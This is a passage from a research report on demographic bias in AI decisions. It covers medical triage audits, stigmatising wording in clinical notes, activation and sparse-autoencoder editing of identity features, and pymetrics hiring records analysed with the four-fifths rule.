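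The preference for women may still come from an association that these tests don't measure. In all six models' answers, violence for a good cause was more acceptable against a man than against a woman. Havinga relates this to people's tendency to protect women more than men, which psychologists call moral chivalry. A model that associates women with deserving protection could approve their requests more often, even if it also associates women with secretarial work. Its decisions would then follow the stereotype about protection despite the one about jobs. The study did not test whether the models' moral judgements caused their decisions.

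Identity can also affect decisions without favouring any group consistently. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds by 3.85 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. The shifts varied widely from one decision to the next, whereas a fixed bonus for one group would produce a similar shift in every decision. Given the same text about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men and Qwen favoured women. An applicant can lose a scholarship because of such a shift even if the model has no stereotype about who deserves one and each group's gains and losses cancel out over the experiment's 65 decisions.

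## Medical triage and treatment recommendations

Some links between a patient's demographic group and an illness are evidence for diagnosis, while others are prejudice, so a method that removes both can make care worse.

### Accurate, false and exaggerated links

About 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, according to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In a population with as many women as men, a woman is therefore 66 / 34, or about 1.94, times as likely as a man to have the disease. Suppose a man with certain symptoms has a 20% chance of having it, or odds of 0.25. If the symptoms are equally informative in both sexes, a woman with the same symptoms has odds of 0.25 × 1.94 = 0.49, or a chance of about 33%.

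A clinic that orders a blood test whenever the chance exceeds 30% should test the woman but not the man. A model that doesn't know the patient's sex has to give both the same estimate, which is about 26% if equal numbers of women and men have these symptoms. Because 26% is below the clinic's threshold, the woman misses a test she should have had.

Other links are false, and removing them should improve care rather than harm it. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which white medical students and junior doctors who held false beliefs about the biology of Black people rated Black patients' pain lower and chose less accurate treatment. Language models can learn similar falsehoods from text. *Same child, different risk* describes research by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

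A link can also be accurate but too strong. In 2024, Zack and colleagues showed this for GPT-4 by asking it to write example cases of patients with particular illnesses. Ahsan and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo 7B. The table compares the models' cases with real patients, mostly from American studies.

| Illness and group | GPT-4's cases | OLMo's cases | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, women | 97% | – | 66% |
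| Multiple sclerosis, women | 96% | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 97% | 98% | 64% |
| Sarcoidosis, Black patients | – | 69% | 38% |
| Hepatitis B, Asian patients | – | 74% | 21% |

Asking a model for an example patient encourages it to describe the most typical one, so these figures don't show that the models would misjudge a real patient. But if a model did use the 97% figure in a diagnosis, it would give the man in the arthritis example a chance of under 2% instead of 20%. The remedy would be to weaken the link to its true strength rather than delete it.

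### Emergency cases with different patient labels

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) is a counterfactual audit of language models in emergency medicine, using patient labels such as "Black", "unhoused" and "high-income". The final version, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, covers nine models and 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

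Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports the main differences from doctors' judgements and from the models' own answers without a label:

- Urgency: the models more often recommended urgent care or invasive procedures for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+.
- Tests: they recommended significantly more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and often only basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes.
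- Mental health: they recommended assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted.

In the first version of the study, with 500 cases and 432,000 answers, the size of the effect depended heavily on the question. For questions about urgency, tests and treatment, the labels shifted no model's answers by more than 2.4% of the scale on average. For questions about mental health, the average shift ranged from 2.2% in one Gemma 2 model to 25.0% in Qwen 2 72B.

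One case described a 45-year-old who had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Without a demographic label, most models didn't recommend a mental health assessment, and two doctors agreed that none was needed. When the label gave the patient's sexual orientation, even as "heterosexual", at least five of the nine models recommended one. Emergency notes rarely mention sexual orientation, so the models may have treated any mention of it as relevant. That would explain only part of the effect, because the models still recommended assessments more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

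Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, so the link is partly accurate. They object to its size, and to referrals when nothing else suggested a mental health problem. An unnecessary referral can stigmatise patients or distract doctors from a physical illness. A higher urgency rating helps a patient only if the case is urgent. Otherwise it can lead to unnecessary procedures and delay care for someone who needs it sooner.

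For Black patients, the models' bias was the opposite of the pattern in human triage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million American emergency visits, in which staff were 41% more likely to underrate the urgency of Black men than of white women. But that study compared different patients, who may have differed in ways other than race and sex. Models can also disadvantage the groups one would expect. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, Qwen rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

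### Urgency ratings for women and men

Young and Matthews tested five newer models on cases from a Boston hospital's records. The models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. In a "blind" version, they removed the name, gender and age, which should make the two texts in each pair identical.

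The table shows how often the two ratings in a pair differed. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, is the difference between these two numbers as a share of all pairs.

| Model | Ratings differ | Ratings differ, blind version | Ratio, women to men | Net disadvantage for women (points) |
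|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because the ratings differed in more than 5% of pairs. But in the blind version, DeepSeek still changed its rating in 11.9% of pairs, almost as often as when the gender differed. If the blind texts were identical, those changes were random, which casts doubt on the conclusion. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only in Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

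The net figures are more informative because random changes should affect women and men equally and cancel out. They suggest that DeepSeek disadvantaged women in about 4 of every 100 cases. By this measure, Nemotron disadvantaged men about as much as Gemini disadvantaged women, although Nemotron's ratio was much closer to 1. The results for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio to 1.10 without making its ratings less accurate, but DeepSeek's ratio hardly changed, at 2.12. Removing demographic information lowered DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, but it also made all five models agree less with the hospital's nurses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Nemotron's score fell from 0.436 to 0.208, and the other models' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.09. The drop may come mostly from removing age, which matters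 in triage. The nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since they may be biased.

Asking the five models to reason step by step lowered each one's agreement with the nurses. Gemini's ratio became exactly 1.00, but only because it put 93% of cases in the most urgent category. This extreme result may reflect an error in how the researchers extracted the ratings from longer answers.

A hospital that checked only outcomes could have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients the model gave the same rating, the shares of women and men who later died or were admitted or transferred differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This check compares different women and men, so it doesn't show whether the model would have rated a particular woman as more urgent if she had been a man.

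### Stigmatising words in medical notes

The wording of hospital notes can influence a model even if the patient's identity doesn't. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They wrote a neutral version of each case and replaced up to 21 passages with wording that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became a remark that the patient was insisting on his pain score. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

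Each model chose one of four treatments:

- 0 points for the least active option, such as a non-opioid painkiller for a sickle cell crisis
- 50 points for either of two intermediate options, such as a modest dose of morphine
- 100 points for the most extensive option, such as a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid

The effect of the wording is the average score for notes with stigmatising language minus the average score for neutral notes. If stigmatising language moved one patient in five from the most extensive option to an intermediate one, the average would fall by 10 points.

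Stigmatising language shifted all nine models towards less active treatment, although some gave stable recommendations for particular illnesses. A single sentence caused a statistically significant shift, and more sentences caused larger shifts. Language expressing doubt had the strongest effect on treatment. Scores fell most for fibromyalgia, which has no laboratory test to confirm it, and least for sickle cell disease. Changing the wording had far more effect than changing the patient's name, age, gender or race.

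The models also completed a questionnaire, designed for clinicians, about respect for the patient and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate. Questionnaire scores fell sharply in every model and for every illness, even where the recommended treatment barely changed. Qwen and DeepSeek had the largest drops in treatment scores, but Gemini had the largest drop on the questionnaire, so a questionnaire about attitudes would not have identified the models whose treatment decisions were most affected.

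Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each illness. Longer reasoning reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. The benefit shrank with more stigmatising sentences and almost vanished for Gemini in the cirrhosis case. Having the model rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding worked less well. The researchers think models are poor at recognising stigmatising language even when it influences them.

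Some of the replacements may have changed more than the tone. One changed "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" to a statement that the patient "frequently overuses" it, and another changed discomfort during a movement test to "poor effort". Even a careful doctor might read these as different facts. The scores also rest on the assumption that more treatment is better, which may not be true for a high dose of an opioid.

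If doctors write sceptical notes more often about one group, the sceptical wording is also a proxy for that group. An audit that changes only the patient's identity will miss the effect of that wording.

### Finding and editing identity inside the model

Editing a model's activations can show whether it uses a patient's identity. Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo to write cases of multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis and copied its representation of "male" into its activations as it processed the request. When they amplified this representation enough, every patient in the cases was a man. Race was harder to change because information about it was more spread out.

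The edits also changed OLMo's answers on a more realistic task, classifying whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression based on their hospital notes. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when the researchers inserted "female" instead of "male", and 8.3 points more often with "Black" instead of "white". Both differences varied considerably between prompts.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested whether removing an identity, rather than inserting one as these edits did, makes decisions fairer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In two Gemma 2 models, they looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient.

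The feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The feature combined medical evidence with prejudice, so deleting it would remove both.

When the researchers strengthened the feature and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by 9 points at most. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

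Removing the feature changed the example cases the models wrote. In the realistic task, the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of the same condition. For this task, the researchers removed seven to nine features related to race. The table gives the gap in log-odds between the models' judgments of Black and white versions of the same notes. A gap of 0.51 is the difference between a probability of 50% and one of about 62%.

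| Condition | Black patients in example cases, before → after | Racial gap in risk judgements, before | Reduction in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% → 46% | 0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% → 52% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% → 73% | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The edit also made no difference when the models decided whether to give patients pain medication. Before the edit, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five realistic tests, although it overcorrected in the case of cocaine.

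Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. Their method may also partly explain the failure. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed racial gaps in hiring by holding one direction constant at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed features from one layer, or from five in a follow-up. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same medical decisions, so the failure doesn't rule out that associations with race affect such decisions.

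### Equal treatment or justified difference

Most audits in this report treat any effect of identity as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. One of their examples is the American military draft, which applies only to men. They tested whether ten models could make such distinctions, an ability they call difference awareness, using 16,000 questions from eight scenarios. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at this.

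Suppose a test has 100 medical cases in which the patient's sex should change the answer and 100 in which it shouldn't. A model that always ignores sex would fail the first 100 and get the second 100 right, so it would score perfectly on an audit that contained only the second kind.

The right kind of debiasing depends on the goal. If a model should treat all patients the same, developers can hide or erase group identity and check that the answers don't change. If it should treat groups differently where that is medically justified, they have to keep the identity information, remove false links between groups and illnesses, and adjust exaggerated links to the right strength. This requires reliable figures for each illness. A method that shrinks every difference between groups would fail here, because it would shrink the justified ones too.

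Defenders of equal treatment can reply that such figures may reflect unequal care. Young and Matthews cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past treatment. It systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had been spent on treating them, even though they were no less ill.

Whether a link is relevant also depends on the task. Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity as a general goal in medicine, because a model might then ignore clinical features associated with race. But when a model searches one patient's notes for evidence of fibroids, they count any effect of race as bias, even though fibroids are more common among Black women. The model's task there is to find what the notes contain. If a doctor asked it to estimate the patient's overall risk, the same link could be useful.

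Swapping a patient's gender can show that a model's rating changes, but not which rating is right, and even experts could disagree about some cases. When DeepSeek rated patients with chest pain, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, which might be a reason to rate the man as more urgent. However, in one study that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 who had a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die in hospital as men of their age, which is a reason not to make them wait.

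## Records of a hiring system in use

Most audits of hiring use invented applicants or altered résumés, because companies rarely release records of real decisions. An exception is pymetrics, whose models screen job applicants for employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses its records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

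The pymetrics models, which are not language models, score people on how they play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The records therefore can't show whether associations learned from text affect decisions. They are relevant because pymetrics tried to limit group differences in each model before releasing it, and the records show how real applicants then fared. A developer who debiases a language model and tests it on a benchmark faces the same question of whether the result will hold for later applicants.

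### How the company adjusted its models

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how pymetrics built a model for each job:

1. High-performing employees in the job, usually 50 to 100 of them, play the games.
2. A data scientist trains a classifier to tell these employees from a sample of earlier players. The classifier uses features of their play, but not their race or gender.
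3. The data scientist searches for the set of features that predicts best with the least difference between groups.
4. The model scores a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group.
5. If any group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, pymetrics does not release the model.

This procedure debiases decisions rather than associations. A game feature that differs between groups can act as a proxy for group membership, as rugby did in the earlier scoring example, and the search can leave it out. The company's policy is to choose the less biased of two models that predict equally well, according to the auditors' separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues).

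The auditors, from Northeastern University, examined the source code in 2020. They tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the data on existing employees, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four pymetrics employees co-wrote the published paper.

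The audit covered only the tests run before release. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, and they could not confirm that the test group resembled later applicants. The company said that it also tested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not check this.

### The four-fifths rule at a single position

Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to the models' recommendations. A model recommends an applicant if its score is above 0.5, and on average it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position. For each group, the researchers calculated an impact ratio, which the rule requires to be at least 0.8:

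impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 20 of 50 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 40 / 60 = 0.67, which is below 0.8. The researchers also required the difference to be statistically significant, using the formula

z = difference in rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the rate for both groups together, 140 / 250 = 0.56, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The difference of 0.20 gives a z of about 2.5, above the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the position has what American regulators call adverse impact on Black applicants. If the model had recommended 24 of 40 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the impact ratio would be the same, but z would be only 1.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

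Among hundreds of positions, some will fail both tests by chance, so the researchers used a stricter limit designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions. This reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
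|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |

When the data are pooled across all positions, every group easily passes the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. But an analysis of each position separately shows that more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to jobs where the model had adverse impact on Black people.

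The figure of 25.87% counts every application from Black people to the 82 positions, including the many that the models recommended. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the group they recommended most often, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. That is 7.45% of all applications from Black people, or about 29 of every 100 sent to these positions. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 of every 100 sent to the 47 positions. The gaps at these positions were therefore well over the limit.

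The affected positions also received more applications than most. The method partly explains this, because a gap is easier to distinguish from chance when many people apply.

Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in one. But 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on them, compared with the combination of race and gender that had the highest recommendation rate. The company's standard tests covered race and gender separately, so they could miss such a gap. However, comparing more groups makes it more likely that one has a very high rate by chance, which lowers the ratios for the others.

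### How gaps disappear in a total

The simplest way a pooled ratio can hide a gap at one job is by averaging it with jobs that have none. Suppose four jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the models recommend 60% of the white applicants for every job. They recommend 60% of the Black applicants for three of the jobs but only 36% for the fourth. In total, they recommend 54% of Black applicants, so the pooled ratio is 54 / 60 = 0.90, the same as in the pooled pymetrics data, even though the ratio for the fourth job is 0.60.

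Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as gender gaps did across occupations in the résumé study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. But large reversals were rare in the pymetrics records, where only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

A total can even hide a disadvantage that exists at every job, if the groups apply to different jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
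|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,800 of 3,000 (60%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Total | 2,100 of 4,000 (52.5%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 1.05 |

The model's recommendations fail the four-fifths rule for both jobs, but when the jobs are combined, Black applicants seem to have a slight advantage. This is because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends a larger share of applicants of either race.

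Reporting results by occupation, as Carrasco Farré suggested for audits of language models, would have missed some of the adverse impact here. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the limit, although the system had an adverse impact on them in 16.7% of the positions. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation that failed as a whole, with ratios of 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants.

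New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the calculation in its guidance appears to combine data from different positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors examine each position separately.

### What the records cannot settle

Gaps remained after the adjustment, but the records don't show whether it reduced them, because there is no unadjusted version of the same models for comparison. If pymetrics had not searched for less biased features, a position with an impact ratio of 0.70 might have had a ratio of 0.50, or still 0.70. The records also don't show how the employers would have chosen without the models, so they can't support the statement that these tools increase racial bias, which appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers.

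One possible reason for the gaps is that the real applicants differed from the test group. The test group had equal numbers from each racial group and came from people who had applied for many kinds of jobs. A bank may attract applicants with different backgrounds, so a game feature that barely differed between racial groups in the test could differ more among the bank's applicants.

Like demographic parity, the four-fifths rule ignores ability. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't calculate a true positive rate gap. American regulators can investigate a tool because of adverse impact alone, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Employers can defend a test that serves a business need, and the records don't show whether a less discriminatory model would have met that need equally well.

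Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to hide some adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people stated their race. The applicants came from many countries, so a gap between Asian and white applicants may partly reflect differences between countries.

A counterfactual audit that changed only an applicant's stated race would have found no effect, because the models never used that information. The gaps must therefore have come from differences in how people played the games.

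Limiting gaps between groups also does not help people whom every model rejects. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions were independent and each had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. One reason is that the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models evaluated the same results repeatedly. Without a measure of ability, the researchers could not tell whether these people were unsuited to the jobs or the models were repeating a mistake.

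### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

The records do not include the final decisions, which employers made. Human reviewers might correct a biased recommendation or follow it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 528 people in the United States.

Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to white men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one to someone clearly unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by choosing two people from it and one from the other.

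Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations copied the racial bias of three language models that ranked résumés by how close each résumé's embedding was to the job description's. These models favoured white candidates for both high-status jobs, such as construction manager, and low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. The extremely biased recommendations followed a stereotype, with only white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones. The researchers also tested the reverse of each bias.

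The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and the estimated probability that participants did.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs, AI | High-status jobs, people | Low-status jobs, AI | Low-status jobs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
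| Extreme bias | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Extreme bias, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the moderately biased recommendations, and only slightly less biased than the extremely biased ones. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. When the recommendations were balanced, participants' choices did not differ significantly from those made without advice. This suggests that changing a model's recommendations can change the final decision, for better or worse.

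Participants also took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that measured whether they associated white people with high status. Their scores did not help predict their choices, which fits the weak link earlier studies found between implicit associations and behaviour. People who took the test before choosing candidates made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

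The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters would defer to a model. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow a recommendation for someone clearly worse. The participants were also recruited online and were not choosing future colleagues.

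The experiment gave people more opportunity to correct the model than many recruiters have. Participants saw every résumé, whereas a position in the pymetrics records attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore assume that employers rejected most people whom the models did not recommend. When there are fewer applications, people may look further down the list. In one study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, reviewers shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.
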